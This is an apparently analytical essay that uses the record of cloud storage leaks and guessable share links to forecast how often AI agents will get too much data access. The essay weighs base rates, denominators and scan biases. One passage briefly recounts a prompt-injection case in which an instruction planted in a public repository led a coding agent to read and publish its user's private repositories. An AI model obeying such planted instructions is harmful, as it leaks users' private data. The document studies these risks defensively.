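# Forecasting how often AI agents will be given too much data access, from the record of cloud storage leaks

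## Storage permissions, agent permissions and what counts as too much access

Companies and public bodies keep much of their data on computers rented from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. The provider runs the machines, and the customer decides who may read what. Customers often get this wrong, and security researchers have counted the results for more than a decade. These include storage open to the whole internet, links that let strangers open private documents, and databases with no password. The general term is exposure, which means that the wrong people can read the data, whether or not any of them has.

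The same customers now deploy AI agents. An AI agent is a language model with tools and credentials that chooses its own actions toward a goal, such as settling a refund or repairing a program. The administrator who set the storage permissions often also decides what data the agent may read, under the same deadlines. The record on storage is much longer than the record on agents, so it may help to estimate how often agents will get more data than they should, and to identify which changes by the platforms reduced exposure.

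### How stored files become public

The basic unit of cloud storage is the bucket, a named container for files (called a container in Microsoft's Azure). Researchers have studied Amazon's storage service, S3, most closely. Only the owner can read a new S3 bucket until someone changes the permissions. *There's a Hole in that Bucket!* (Continella, Polino and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways to change them. An access control list (ACL) belongs to a single bucket or file and sets out who may do what with it. It can give access to a particular account or to a ready-made group. The group AllUsers means anyone on the internet. The group AuthenticatedUsers means anyone with an AWS account at any company, but a hurried administrator can easily think it means only people at their own company. A bucket policy is a short text of rules that can cover a whole bucket, so a single rule with a wildcard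 in the field for who gets access can open every file to anyone.

Listing, reading and writing are separate permissions. An administrator who uses the S3 console to let everyone "list objects" shows strangers the file names, but as AWS explains, the bucket's ACL alone does not let them download anything. Continella and colleagues call a bucket public when strangers can list its files, and they test separately whether strangers can read or overwrite them. Amazon's own test is stricter about who gets access. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 treats a bucket policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as a named account or a known network. A policy that allows a range of more than about 16.8 million internet addresses still counts as public, as does a policy with a single rule that grants public access, even if all its other rules are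 restrictive.

The public access block is a setting that overrides both mechanisms to keep a bucket or a whole account from being public. Two of its four switches reject new public ACLs and policies, and the other two cancel the effect of existing ones. S3 checks for a block on the bucket, on the account and on the organisation that owns the account, and applies the most restrictive combination. AWS recommends the account-wide version because someone who can edit a bucket's policy could add a rule that lets them turn off that bucket's own block. The block leaves the old ACLs and policies in place, so removing it makes the bucket public again. According to AWS's *ACCT.08*, the block has been on by default for buckets created since 28 April 2023.

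This layering affects counts of exposed buckets. A bucket with a public policy can still be closed if a block overrides the policy. A researcher who scans from outside sees only whether the bucket is open. A company that collects telemetry (configuration data read from inside its customers' accounts) sees every layer, but only for its own customers.

When the owner of a document presses "share", the service creates a share link, a web address that opens the document for anyone who has it, without the owner having to list names. People can copy the link, forward it, or paste it into a page that a search engine crawls. Many services also offer narrower links that open only for colleagues or particular people.

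### Three routes by which an agent gets data

Security engineers judge all such permissions by least privilege, a rule from the 1970s that a person or program should get only the permissions its task requires. The rule seldom holds in practice. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a code-hosting site, had more permissions than they needed. The paper also distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. A permission is an operation on a resource, such as reading a customer table. A grant is the decision to give a permission, and a credential is the key or token a program uses to exercise it. An agent's real reach is everything it can bring about through any credential available to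 it, including credentials that a tool holds on its behalf.

Suppose an online garden furniture shop wants an agent to answer customers who ask where their parcel is. The agent needs to read only one of the thirty tables in the shop's database, the one that lists customers and their deliveries. The other tables include payroll, supplier contracts and card disputes.

The agent can have a **service identity**, an account that belongs to a program and carries its own permissions. An engineer creates the account, writes a narrow permission and gets an "access denied" error. The engineer widens the permission a little and gets another error, then attaches a ready-made policy that allows reading every table, and the agent works. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022), a telemetry survey by a company that sells monitoring software, gives much the same explanation for loose permissions in general.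 Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) treats one harmless-looking ready-made policy, AmazonDynamoDBReadOnlyAccess, which covers an AWS database service, as a sign of excessive data access. *Back to the Future*, an article by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cruder method, in which the engineer gives the agent a long-lived API key. This is a fixed string that lets any program that has it call a service, usually with no limit on which parts.

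**The user's own permissions.** The agent can instead run inside a support clerk's login. If the clerk once covered for someone in payroll and nobody withdrew the access afterwards, the agent can read payroll data too. The database allows the requests because they come from an account with that access. NIST describes this pattern for agents that people run on their own computers, where the agent can impersonate the user and reach whatever the user's account reaches. Office assistants also rely on the user's permissions, but in a more controlled way. Microsoft says its Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers questions from a company's documents, email and chats, surfaces only data that the individual user has at least permission to view. This limits what Copilot can show, but still includes anything the user can view through old permissions that nobody removed.

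**A connector.** The company can also use a ready-made link between the agent and the database. A widely used standard for such links is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI developer Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer tools or data to agents. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's device, from remote ones, which sit on a network and need the protections of any web application. The furniture company sets up a remote server, stores a database password in it and offers the agent a tool called "run query". The agent now has no database permission of its own, but the server has permission for all thirty tables and runs any query it receives. If the engineer also forgets to put a login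 on the server, strangers can query the database without going through the agent. Zhou and colleagues found a similar real case, in which an internal customer-records server without a login let anyone query over 5,000 records.

A connector acts through either a service identity or a user's permission, so it is not strictly a third kind of permission. Users typically delegate their permission through OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on an account elsewhere without being given the password. Connectors still need separate treatment because the credential may be stored where neither the user nor the agent's developer checks, and because access is often broad when the available permission options are coarse. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that reaches GitHub through an MCP server. If the user logs in with an older type of access token that has the broad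 "repo" scope, the assistant can use roughly 40 tools on any repository open to that user, and 16 of those tools can make changes. It needs only two read-only tools in a single repository to summarise that repository's open issues.

The other 38 tools matter more because agents read text from strangers and may follow instructions in it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report in which a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented this. But that token would not let the agent write to the repository, which it would need to do if the user next asked it to fix a failing build. People grant broad access partly because they don't want to grant more an hour later.

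### Three events to forecast

The furniture company could end up with an agent that strangers can use, an agent that can read payroll, or an assistant that tells a clerk what the managers earn. Each needs its own forecast, because different people can see each problem and each resembles a different part of the cloud storage record.

| Event | One instance | Denominator | Who can observe it | Nearest storage record |
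|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open agent | An agent, or a tool server behind one, that carries out a stranger's request without a login | Agents and tool servers reachable from the internet | Anyone who scans from outside | Public buckets; databases without a password |
| Over-permissioned agent | An agent whose credentials reach at least one table, bucket, mailbox or repository outside its written purpose | Deployed agents | The owner, the platform, or a vendor with telemetry | Cloud servers with excessive data access; access that platforms grant by default |
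| Oversharing assistant | A user to whom the assistant returns at least one item that the item's owner did not mean that user to see | Pairs of an assistant and a user | Administrators who review permissions; users, by accident | Share links and folders with too wide an audience |

Open agents are closely comparable to public buckets because an outside scan can find both in much the same way. Such a scan shows that strangers can get in, but not whether the owner intended this. A chat assistant on a shop's website is open on purpose, and so is a bucket that serves a website's pictures. Datadog leaves website buckets out of its 2024 count for that reason. Many of the remaining public buckets also seem to hold nothing sensitive. CIO Dive reported that nearly one in ten publicly accessible buckets contained sensitive data, based on scans by the security company Tenable between October 2024 and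 March 2025. Zhou and colleagues likewise sampled servers that had no login and found that most were tests or demonstrations. A forecast of open agents should therefore also estimate the share that give access to sensitive data.

The forecast rate of over-permissioned agents depends largely on how the forecaster defines excessive access. In the GitHub study, the over-privileged share was 99.8%. In 2024, Datadog found excessive data access on 17.6% of the AWS virtual servers it examined. Differences between the programs may explain part of that gap, but the definition matters too. Datadog counted only servers with access to all the data of some kind, such as every bucket in the account, whereas under a strict reading of least privilege, a single unneeded permission is excessive.

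Unlike most ordinary programs, an agent may need to take actions that nobody can fully predict at deployment. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) raise the question of how to establish least privilege for such an agent in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft seeking industry comments. Parkinson and colleagues point out that permissions wide enough for all of a general-purpose agent's tasks will often exceed what any one task needs. If access were judged task by task, most general-purpose agents would probably count as over-permissioned, and the forecast would carry little information. The table therefore judges access against the agent's written purpose. This standard is looser, and an owner can evade it by writing a vague purpose, but two reviewers with the same documents should usually agree. The furniture agent clearly fails it,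 because its written purpose covers only parcels and its credentials also give it access to payroll.

When an AI assistant exposes too much data, the cause is usually permissions that were too broad before it was installed. Microsoft gives the example of an "HR Benefits" site that all employees can see when only the HR team should. The causes it lists include site settings that admit everyone in the organisation, sharing options that default to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match those of the surrounding site. Microsoft also tells administrators that their choice of link types affects what Copilot can surface. A clerk who previously had to know that the HR site existed and look for it can now ask the assistant about benefits and may get an answer drawn from a file the clerk had never heard of. The closest parallel in cloud storage is a share link that stayed private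 only because nobody had found it.

Counting cases of too much access requires knowing what the owner intended, which permission settings don't record. An administrator can use the settings only to list possible cases. For example, Microsoft's customer notice *MC1450131* announces a report of content that is open to "Everyone" or to "Everyone except external users". Some of that content, such as a canteen menu, will have been shared that widely on purpose.

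The events also overlap. A database server that requires no login and can access all thirty tables is an instance of the first and makes the agent using it an instance of the second, so adding the rates together would count such cases twice.

### Base rates, reference classes and denominators

A base rate is how often an event happened in past cases of the same kind. A forecaster estimating the chance that a new agent will have too much access could start from the particulars (a careful engineer, a small company), or start from the base rate and then adjust for the particulars. Using a base rate requires a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. Choosing a reference class is a judgement, and a forecaster will usually want to weigh several.

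Cloud storage leaks can help forecast agent access because the permission systems, people and pressures are largely the same. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) similarly argues that AI changes the speed and scale of cloud security but not its fundamentals. However, a bucket can be useful while completely private, so the share of public buckets measures how often people open up something that started out closed. The furniture agent is useless until someone gives it data, so someone has to grant access in every such deployment and may grant too much. Bucket counts therefore look like a fair guide to how common open agents will be, but probably underestimate how common over-permissioned ones will be. Datadog's figure for servers with excessive data access is a better starting point for estimating over-permissioned agents.

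A forecaster first has to choose a denominator, such as buckets or organisations. Datadog found in 2022 that 2% of S3 buckets were public and that 36% of organisations using S3 had at least one public bucket. Both figures describe the same buckets in the same month. If the share of organisations were still 36% in a later year, someone who compared it with the earlier 2% would wrongly infer an eighteenfold rise.

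A simple formula connects the two kinds of rate. If each bucket has probability p of being public, and the buckets are independent of each other, an organisation with n buckets has at least one public bucket with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Datadog's 2024 figure for p is 1.48%. With 100 buckets:

1 − (1 − 0.0148)^100 ≈ 0.77

So a rate that seems negligible for one bucket gives a 77% chance for the whole organisation. With 10 buckets the chance is 14%, and with 500 it is above 99.9%.

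Real buckets are not independent, because one engineer's template can set up forty of them in the same way and one account-wide block closes them all. Public buckets therefore cluster in some organisations, which brings the share of organisations with at least one below 77%. Suppose that every organisation has 100 buckets, that four organisations in five use an account-wide block and have no public buckets, and that in the fifth organisation 7.4% of buckets are public. The overall rate is still 1.48%, but only about 20% of organisations now have a public bucket. In the extreme case, where each organisation's buckets are either all public or all private, the share falls to 1.48%. The expected number of public buckets is 1.48 per hundred in every case, so clustering matters for forecasting how many organisations have a problem but not for forecasting the total amount of exposed data.

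At the 2022 rate of 2% per bucket, independence would produce the observed 36% of organisations if each had about 22 buckets, and 87% if each had 100. Datadog didn't publish the number of buckets per organisation, so we can't tell from these figures how strong the clustering was. Differences in the number of buckets between organisations also lower the percentage, as clustering does.

The rate also depends on whether it is averaged across organisations or across servers. In 2024 Datadog measured how many virtual servers enforced a protection against credential theft. The average organisation enforced it on 47% of its servers, but only 32% of all servers had it, because organisations with many servers enforced it on a smaller share of them.

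Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) reports that 18% of organisations have overprivileged AI identities. The similarity to Datadog's 17.6% of servers with excessive data access is meaningless, because one figure counts organisations and the other counts machines. If 17.6% of AI identities were overprivileged, independently of one another, an organisation with ten AI identities would have an 86% chance of having at least one that was overprivileged. Tenable's 18% could reflect a much lower rate per identity, strong clustering of overprivileged identities within some organisations, or most organisations having few AI identities.

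The forecaster also has to specify the period the count covers. A bucket that stays open for three years turns up in every annual survey, while an agent that runs for ten minutes will probably turn up in none, and NIST notes that short-lived agents are common. The share of agents with too much access on a given day can therefore differ a lot from the share among all agents deployed during the year, even if nobody's habits have changed. The yearly share is the right measure of how often people grant too much access, but it is harder to observe.

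## How often storage buckets have been left open

Published estimates of the share of S3 buckets open to the public range from about 1.5% to about 16%. The high figures come from researchers who scan buckets from outside, and the low ones come from Datadog's telemetry. The data all predate 2025, so today's rate could be different.

### Counts from outside

Outsiders have no list of S3 buckets to sample from. Researchers can scan every IPv4 address, but they need a bucket's name to reach it, and *Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) estimates that there are roughly 10^101 possible names. Every outside count therefore starts with names that somebody guessed or found, and the source of those names affects the result.

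Will Vandevanter of the security company Rapid7 published an early count of open Amazon S3 buckets in March 2013. Vandevanter explains in Help Net Security's *Thousands of Amazon S3 buckets left open exposing private data* that most of the bucket names came from links that an internet-wide scanning project had already collected. Others came from a search engine or were guesses based on the names of large companies and popular websites. Of the 12,328 buckets found, 1,951 (15.8%) were public, meaning that anyone could list their contents. The public buckets listed more than 126 billion files, too many to test individually, so Rapid7 reviewed a sample of about 40,000. Roughly 60% of the listed files were images, most of them harmless. The sample contained a car dealership's sales records, database backups and source code with passwords in it.

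Prince (2013), in *Amazon S3 Users Exposing Data to Public Due to Bad 'Bucket' Settings*, reported that Vandevanter had expected individuals to make this mistake but was surprised to find it so often at large companies. Vandevanter guessed that people loosen a permission while troubleshooting and don't realise what they have opened. An engineer who widens an agent's access until the errors stop makes a similar mistake.

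Five years later, the security company HTTPCS examined 100,000 buckets and found that 10% were public. It counted a bucket as public if it gave everyone at least one permission, which is a looser definition than Rapid7's. According to Tripwire, another security company, 58% of the public buckets contained readable files and 20% let strangers write to them. So 5.8% of all the buckets examined had readable files and 2% were writable.

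Between February and June 2018, Continella and colleagues carried out the most careful of the early counts. They found 240,461 buckets, 55% by guessing their names, 44% from passive DNS (records that security companies keep of the names computers have looked up on the internet), and 1% from links on popular websites. Strangers could list the files in 34,145 of the buckets, or 14.2%.

To test for readable files without opening any, the team picked 30 files at random from each listable bucket and requested only their headers. At least one file was readable in 27,492 buckets (11.4% of the sample), and in about a quarter of those, some of the 30 files were closed. The team also tried to leave a small warning text file, and succeeded in 6,599 buckets (2.7%). The paper's introduction gives lower shares for the three tests (11.01%, 8.46% and 2.29%), but the higher figures are the ones to use because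 they agree with both the results table and the conclusion.

In response to a leak in the news in December 2022, Censys, a company that collects internet scan data, found 7,640 potential S3 buckets in under an hour. Of these, 1,235 (16%) allowed anonymous reading. Censys called the buckets "potential", so some may not have been real, in which case the true share would be higher.

### The denominator in *Stratosphere*

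Cable and colleagues extended the count to Google and Alibaba as well as Amazon. They collected bucket names from passive DNS, the search engine Bing and public code on GitHub, then trained programs on those names to propose similar ones, using methods from password-guessing research. They counted a bucket as public if a stranger could list its files. They report 2.1 million valid buckets, "173K (13%)" of them public.

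But 173,000 is only 8.2% of 2.1 million. A 13% share would require a total of about 1.33 million. The larger total probably counts some buckets more than once. The thirteen rows in the paper's table of sources add up to 2.15 million, but the same bucket can appear in several rows. Elsewhere the paper gives counts of unique buckets: 532,284 from passive DNS and search, another 189,000 from existing scanners and a public catalogue of open buckets, and 599,016 from the new programs. These add up to 1.32 million, and 173,000 is 13.1% of that.

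This reconstruction doesn't explain why the paper lists 773,595 buckets for one passive DNS source, Farsight, which is more than the supposed unique total for all the passive DNS and search sources together. The percentages in the paper's table of permissions also imply that, for Amazon alone, about 109,000 of 1.23 million buckets were public, or 9%. It seems safest to read the result as between 8% and 13%.

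The rows of the source table are more useful to a forecaster than the total. The same team applied the same test to every row, so differences between rows mostly reflect where the names came from.

| Source of the names | Buckets found | Share public | Share of public buckets with sensitive-looking file names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of open buckets | 42,074 | 89% | 5% |
| Bing | 16,998 | 25% | 26% |
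| Public code on GitHub | 4,444 | 19% | 14% |
| Passive DNS (VirusTotal) | 91,414 | 19% | 14% |
| Passive DNS (Farsight) | 773,595 | 12% | 3% |
| Rebuilt version of the 2018 guessing program | 125,712 | 13% | 1% |
| Random strings | 77,985 | 6% | 1% |
| The new program with the highest hit rate | 286,610 | 5% | 2% |

The catalogue is an extreme case, because people consult it to find open buckets. Even without it, the public share ranges from 5% to 25%. Bing finds a bucket only if something on the open web leads to it, so its sample contains many public ones. A guessing program can also find private buckets that no web page has mentioned.

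### Counts from inside customers' accounts

Datadog reads the configuration of every bucket in the accounts its customers connect, so it doesn't have to guess bucket names. In 2022 it found that 2% of buckets were public across more than 600 organisations. It counted a bucket as public if the bucket's policy allowed anyone to perform some action without conditions, or if its ACL gave full control to everyone or to anyone with an AWS account.

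By 2024, Datadog's sample had grown to thousands of organisations and its definition of a public bucket had narrowed. Datadog counted a bucket as public only if its policy let anyone read every file and no public access block prevented this. This definition excludes buckets opened through an ACL, buckets with a single open folder, and all buckets that use S3's website feature. Under it, 1.48% of S3 buckets were public in September 2024, compared with 1.5% a year earlier. The change in definition could easily explain the drop from 2% in 2022.

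There seems to be no newer figure, so the best available rate is more than two years old. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, says adoption of public access blocks was levelling off but gives no rate for public buckets, and Datadog's November 2026 edition doesn't give one either.

### Why the counts differ about tenfold

Continella and colleagues' 14.2% is 9.6 times Datadog's 1.48%. Several causes contribute to the gap, but the main one is probably that public buckets are easier to find. One can work out how much easier they would have to be to explain all of it. Suppose the true rate was 1.48%, and compare the odds that a bucket is public in the scan with the odds in reality:

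(0.142 / 0.858) ÷ (0.0148 / 0.9852) ≈ 11

So a public bucket would have to be about 11 times as likely as a private one to end up in the scan, which is a large difference but not an absurd one. A bucket of product photographs gets links from web pages and requests from thousands of visitors' computers, which leave traces in search engines and DNS records. A bucket of nightly backups may get requests only from the company's own servers. In *Stratosphere*, the odds that a bucket was public were nearly seven times as high among names from Bing as among names from the best guessing program. The method, year and definition were roughly the same for both groups.

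Outside scans also miss some of the buckets that matter most. Cable and colleagues rebuilt the name-guessing program that Continella and colleagues described and ran it for a month. More than 99% of the valid names it guessed had three or four characters, but 98% of the buckets in the passive sources had longer names. Vulnerable buckets, meaning those with sensitive-looking files or with permissions that let strangers write, delete or change access, were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name. Cable and colleagues estimate that the program would have found 3.2 times as many buckets with sensitive files, in the same number of guesses, if its names had been as complex as Farsight's.

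The criticism is fair but applies to only part of the 2018 count. Continella and colleagues hadn't published all their settings, so the rebuilt program used equal probabilities where the original may have used different ones. In the original, combinations of three or four characters supplied 4% of the buckets found by guessing, while single dictionary words, often with letters added or removed, supplied 93%. Nearly half of the full sample came from passive DNS, which does pick up complicated names. The finding gives more reason to distrust early estimates of how many public buckets held sensitive data than to revise the 14.2%.

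Telemetry has the opposite bias. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring, so they probably have someone whose job includes closing public buckets. Datadog acknowledged in 2022 that its customer base biases the results, though it argued that the organisations were varied enough to represent AWS users generally. It also said that customers may not connect all their accounts, such as those used for testing and development. An outside scan can find buckets in test accounts, where people tend to be more careless, and buckets left by companies that have gone out of business, which nobody monitors.

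The studies' different dates explain only part of the gap between their results. Amazon launched the public access block in late 2018, after Continella and colleagues had finished, and turned it on for new buckets in 2023. By September 2024 it fully covered 79% of the buckets in Datadog's sample. Datadog doesn't count fully blocked buckets as public, so all the public buckets were among the other 21%, about 7% of which were public. That is close to the 5% and 6% that Cable and colleagues found by guessing, which suggests that blocks account for some of the difference. But Datadog's 2% figure comes from September 2022, only a few months before Censys found 16%, so there was a large gap even between studies with similar dates.

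Some owners make their buckets public on purpose. Calvano (2026), in *Serving static content with cloud storage don't forget the CDN*, put the number of websites serving content directly from S3 in November 2024 at 580,000. Datadog excludes buckets that use the website feature, which an outside scan can't reliably do. Intentionally public buckets can therefore raise a scan's figure relative to Datadog's, but they can also lower it. Visitors to a website need to read its files but not list them, so a carefully configured website bucket looks private to Rapid7 or Continella and colleagues, who tested for listing. Datadog counts that same bucket as public if its owner opened it to readers without using the website feature.

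The outside counts and the telemetry measure different things, and each includes buckets that the other leaves out. In the 2018 scan, 19% of the listable buckets had no readable file among those tested. Datadog's 2024 definition would exclude those buckets, along with any bucket whose owner had opened it through an ACL. Applying a single definition to a random sample of all S3 buckets would probably give a rate between the two groups of estimates, but closer to Datadog's, because outside scans find public buckets more easily than private ones, which greatly inflates their figures.

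### How many public buckets hold sensitive data

A public bucket can be harmless, for example if it holds only product photographs. Four studies have estimated how many public buckets contain sensitive data, each using its own method to decide what counts as sensitive.

Cable and colleagues used file names to judge whether public buckets held sensitive data. They checked up to 100,000 names from each bucket with a tool that recognises 60 patterns typical of private keys, database copies and similar material. By this test, 10.6% of public buckets held sensitive data. The method can flag harmless files and miss sensitive ones, because a file called "backup.sql" may contain only test data, while a list of patients in "final2.xlsx" matches no pattern. The figure also seems inconsistent with the paper's own source table, whose rows add up to just under 10,000 sensitive buckets even with repeats.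 That would be less than 6% of the 173,000 public buckets.

Continella and colleagues searched for a shorter list of file types, such as keys, database copies, backups and password stores. Their counts add up to at most 559 buckets, or 2% of the readable ones. Most of the difference between 2% and 10.6% may therefore come from the longer list of patterns and the harder names.

The earlier figure of nearly one in ten comes from Tenable (2025), the most recent of the four estimates. Tenable's announcement gives the figure as 9% and says that 97% of the sensitive data was restricted or confidential. It doesn't explain how Tenable classified the data, but ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively* lists access keys, encryption keys, usernames and passwords among the contents. The 9% covers several cloud providers. Cybersecurity Dive's article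 on the same study gives 16.7% for Amazon S3 buckets but doesn't make clear whether this refers to public buckets or all of them. If it means public buckets, 9% is too low for S3.

Laminar's *The Data on the Danger of Publicly Exposed S3 Buckets* (2023) gives the highest estimate. Laminar ran its classification software on about 308 million files in 85,214 public buckets and found sensitive data in 21% of the buckets. Scanning the contents of files finds much sensitive data that file names don't reveal. Laminar also used a broader definition of sensitive data, which included ordinary personal details such as names, email addresses and postcodes as well as medical and financial records. Laminar doesn't explain how it chose the buckets, and some of its examples come from private buckets in which individual files were public.

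Laminar concluded that most of the sensitive data it found was misplaced, meaning that someone had added it to a bucket that was public for a good reason and whose other files belonged there. A count of misconfigured buckets misses such cases because the owner intended the permission. Datadog excludes website buckets, which is sensible for counting permission mistakes but removes many of the places where misplaced files are likely to be. An agent could expose data in the same way if its access was right when granted and a colleague later saved a salary file in a folder shared with it.

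Multiplying the share of buckets that are public by the share of public buckets with sensitive data gives a rate for all buckets:

1.48% × 9% ≈ 0.13%

That is about 13 buckets in 10,000, or 0.13%. If buckets were independent, a company with 100 of them would have about a 12% chance of exposing sensitive data in at least one. Using Laminar's 21% raises the rate to 0.31%. Using the 2018 scan's 14.2% and the 10.6% from *Stratosphere* raises it to 1.5%, more than ten times the first rate.

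Multiplying the two figures is valid only if both cover the same kind of public bucket, and they probably don't. Datadog left out website buckets, and Tenable doesn't say whether it did. Website buckets are numerous and mostly harmless, so including them would lower the sensitive share. If Tenable included them, the share among Datadog's public buckets could be well above 9%.

### How soon strangers find an open bucket

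A forecast of harm also needs to account for how quickly strangers find an open bucket. Researchers have measured this with decoys, which are open buckets that no legitimate user has reason to visit.

In October 2020 Cable and colleagues created 35 decoy buckets on each of the three cloud services, using the same names on all three. The names included dictionary words, combinations with an organisation's name, and random strings of up to 16 characters. Anyone could read the buckets or write to them. The first uninvited requests arrived within 24 hours. By January 2021 the decoys had received 563 requests, with more than four times as much traffic on AWS as on the other services. No visitor tried to write anything, although 47 requests to the AWS decoys checked the permissions. In two cases a person seems to have opened files by hand.

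The 24-hour figure measures how soon somebody finds one of a large group of open buckets. A single bucket with an obscure name might stay unnoticed for much longer. The 105 decoys received 563 requests over roughly three months, an average of about five each, and some may have had none for weeks.

A later study, APNIC's *Using honeybuckets to characterize cloud storage scanning in the wild* (2024), supports this reading. In a pilot, researchers set up more than 100 public S3 buckets as decoys, varied their names, and published links to some of them. Visitors found the buckets by guessing their exact names, not through the published links. Buckets named after companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws received more traffic than those named after other companies. Some malicious visitors read the sensitive files and understood them.

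If strangers find buckets mainly by guessing names, vulnerable buckets probably stay hidden longer than the average decoy because their names tend to be harder to guess. But this protection is weak. Cable and colleagues showed that programs trained on real bucket names can guess many of the complicated ones too.

### The range to carry forward

The outside and inside counts cover different groups of buckets and shouldn't be averaged, so the ranges below are separate. The endpoints are judgements based on the studies above and have no statistical confidence level.

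| Rate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 buckets that are public, at companies that pay for monitoring | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Buckets that are public, among those an outside scan finds | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Public buckets that hold sensitive data | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| All buckets at monitored companies that expose sensitive data | 0.05% | 0.13% | 0.6% |

The low end of the first row accounts for old buckets disappearing while new ones start out closed. The high end accounts for ACLs, individual open folders and test accounts that customers never connected. The last row is the first row multiplied by the third. Its extremes are unlikely because both inputs would have to be off in the same direction.

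For open agents, which row to use depends on how someone will check the forecast. If the check is an outside scan, the second row is the better starting point, since such a scan is likely to find public agents more easily than private ones, as the bucket scans did with buckets. A company with a full inventory of its own agents should start near 1.5% when forecasting how many of them strangers will be able to use.

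## Share links that could be guessed or searched

When a document is shared with "anyone with the link", anyone who obtains its address can open it, even if the owner never sent them the link.

Strangers have found share links by guessing their addresses and by using search engines. Often the person who made the link also misunderstood how many people could use it. A forecaster needs to separate these causes because they have different remedies. For example, a longer address prevents guessing but doesn't protect a link that someone has posted on a forum.

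### Why length matters

The part of the address that a guesser has to get right is the token. If a service draws each character at random from the 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits, six characters give

62^6 ≈ 5.7 × 10^10

possible addresses. The chance that one random guess hits is the number of live links divided by that total. With a million live links it is about 1 in 57,000, but a popular service may have billions of links. The table assumes 24 billion, roughly what one popular service had in use at six characters in the mid-2010s.

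| Random token | Possible addresses | Average guesses per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 characters | 5.7 × 10^10 | 2.4 |
| 10 characters | 8.4 × 10^17 | 35 million |
| 128 bits (about 22 characters) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^28 |

At a million guesses a second, someone trying to hit a 128-bit token would need about 450 trillion years on average.

### Shortened links to OneDrive

The 24 billion figure comes from *Gone in Six Characters* (Georgiev and Shmatikov, 2016), which studied links that services had shortened to make them easier to send. Microsoft's file-storage service OneDrive offered to shorten its links through Bitly. The full OneDrive address could contain a long key, but the short link led straight to that address, so a stranger needed only the short token.

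Georgiev and Shmatikov tried 100 million random six-character tokens, and 42% matched an existing link. They tried another 100 million seven-character tokens, nearly all of which began with the same digit, and 29% matched. Most of the links in the two samples were unrelated to file storage, but 66,605 led to OneDrive. Of those, 47,365 still worked, or about one working OneDrive link in every 4,200 guesses.

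Until early 2016, the address of one shared OneDrive file could reveal other files that the same person had shared, including some that had no short link. Starting from 24,199 of the working links, each to a different account, the researchers found about 1.33 million files, an average of 55 per account. They looked only at file names and similar details, not at the contents. About 7% of the accounts had a folder that strangers could write to, and OneDrive would copy anything a stranger put there to the owner's computers.

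This sample avoids the main bias of the bucket scans because every short link of a given length had the same chance of being found. The 7% is therefore a fair estimate for accounts with short links, although accounts with many links were more likely to appear. The estimate doesn't cover OneDrive users who never shortened a link.

The same samples contained only 458 links to Google Drive folders. Google hadn't built a link shortener into Drive, so users had to find one themselves. The comparison is rough, because the OneDrive count includes links to single files, but it suggests that most people shortened a link only when the service offered to do it for them.

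Google built short links into its maps, with tokens of five characters. Of nearly 64 million guesses, 37.5% led to a map. These maps included more than 16,000 sets of directions between a hospital and a residential address.

Georgiev and Shmatikov told Google about the map links on 15 September 2015, and by 21 September new links had tokens of 11 or 12 characters. If the number of links stayed the same, 11 characters would raise the average number of guesses per hit from under three to about 150 billion. This follows from the arithmetic, so a repeat scan is hardly needed to confirm it. Microsoft replied that OneDrive's short links appeared to work as designed. In March 2016 it removed the option to shorten links, but said their report had played no part in the decision. Existing short links still worked when the paper came out.

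### Readable links at Box

A long link is hard to guess only if its characters are random. Box, a company that stores files for businesses, lets customers replace the random token with words of their own. The security company Sophos cites Box's example of a car maker that wants people to find its press releases. A ten-letter word is much easier to guess than a random ten-character token, because there are only tens of thousands of common words to try.

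In March 2019 the security company Adversis reported that strangers could find sensitive files through these custom links. Engadget's *Dozens of companies using Box inadvertently shared private data (updated)* (2019) gives the scale as more than 90 companies, hundreds of thousands of documents and terabytes of data, while a notice to staff at the University of Illinois (2019) refers to hundreds of Box customers. The files included passport photos, bank account numbers and prototype designs, although SecurityWeek describes most of the data as public and only some as sensitive. According to the news site CyberScoop, Adversis considered a company's Box account easier to find than an open Amazon bucket but less likely to contain a full database.

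Guessable addresses were the direct cause of the leaks, but misunderstanding contributed. Box accounts were private by default, so an employee had to make each public link. Engadget reported that the companies apparently didn't understand how these links worked. Some employees probably thought that only the client they sent a link to could open it.

Box changed its guidance to warn that strangers could guess custom links. In a statement carried by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, it also promised clearer settings, better policies for administrators and more controls on shared links. There seems to be no later count of exposed Box files, so the effect of these changes is unknown. The University of Illinois had already made its links open only for invited people by default, and had kept that setting despite years of complaints. The university credited the default with limiting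 accidental leaks but published no measurement. Caltech IMSS's guide *Sharing Box Content* (2023) still classed both ordinary "people with the link" links and custom links as public and easy to discover, and recommended expiry dates.

### Conversations in search results

A search engine finds pages by following links from other pages. Once someone posts a link where the engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) can read it, the page can appear in search results however long the link's token is. In an early case described by Georgiev and Shmatikov, Google indexed links between 2013 and 2015 that Uber customers had posted to show when they would arrive. The links revealed exact addresses. Uber made them expire after 48 hours, which limits how long strangers can use a link but doesn't stop them from finding it.

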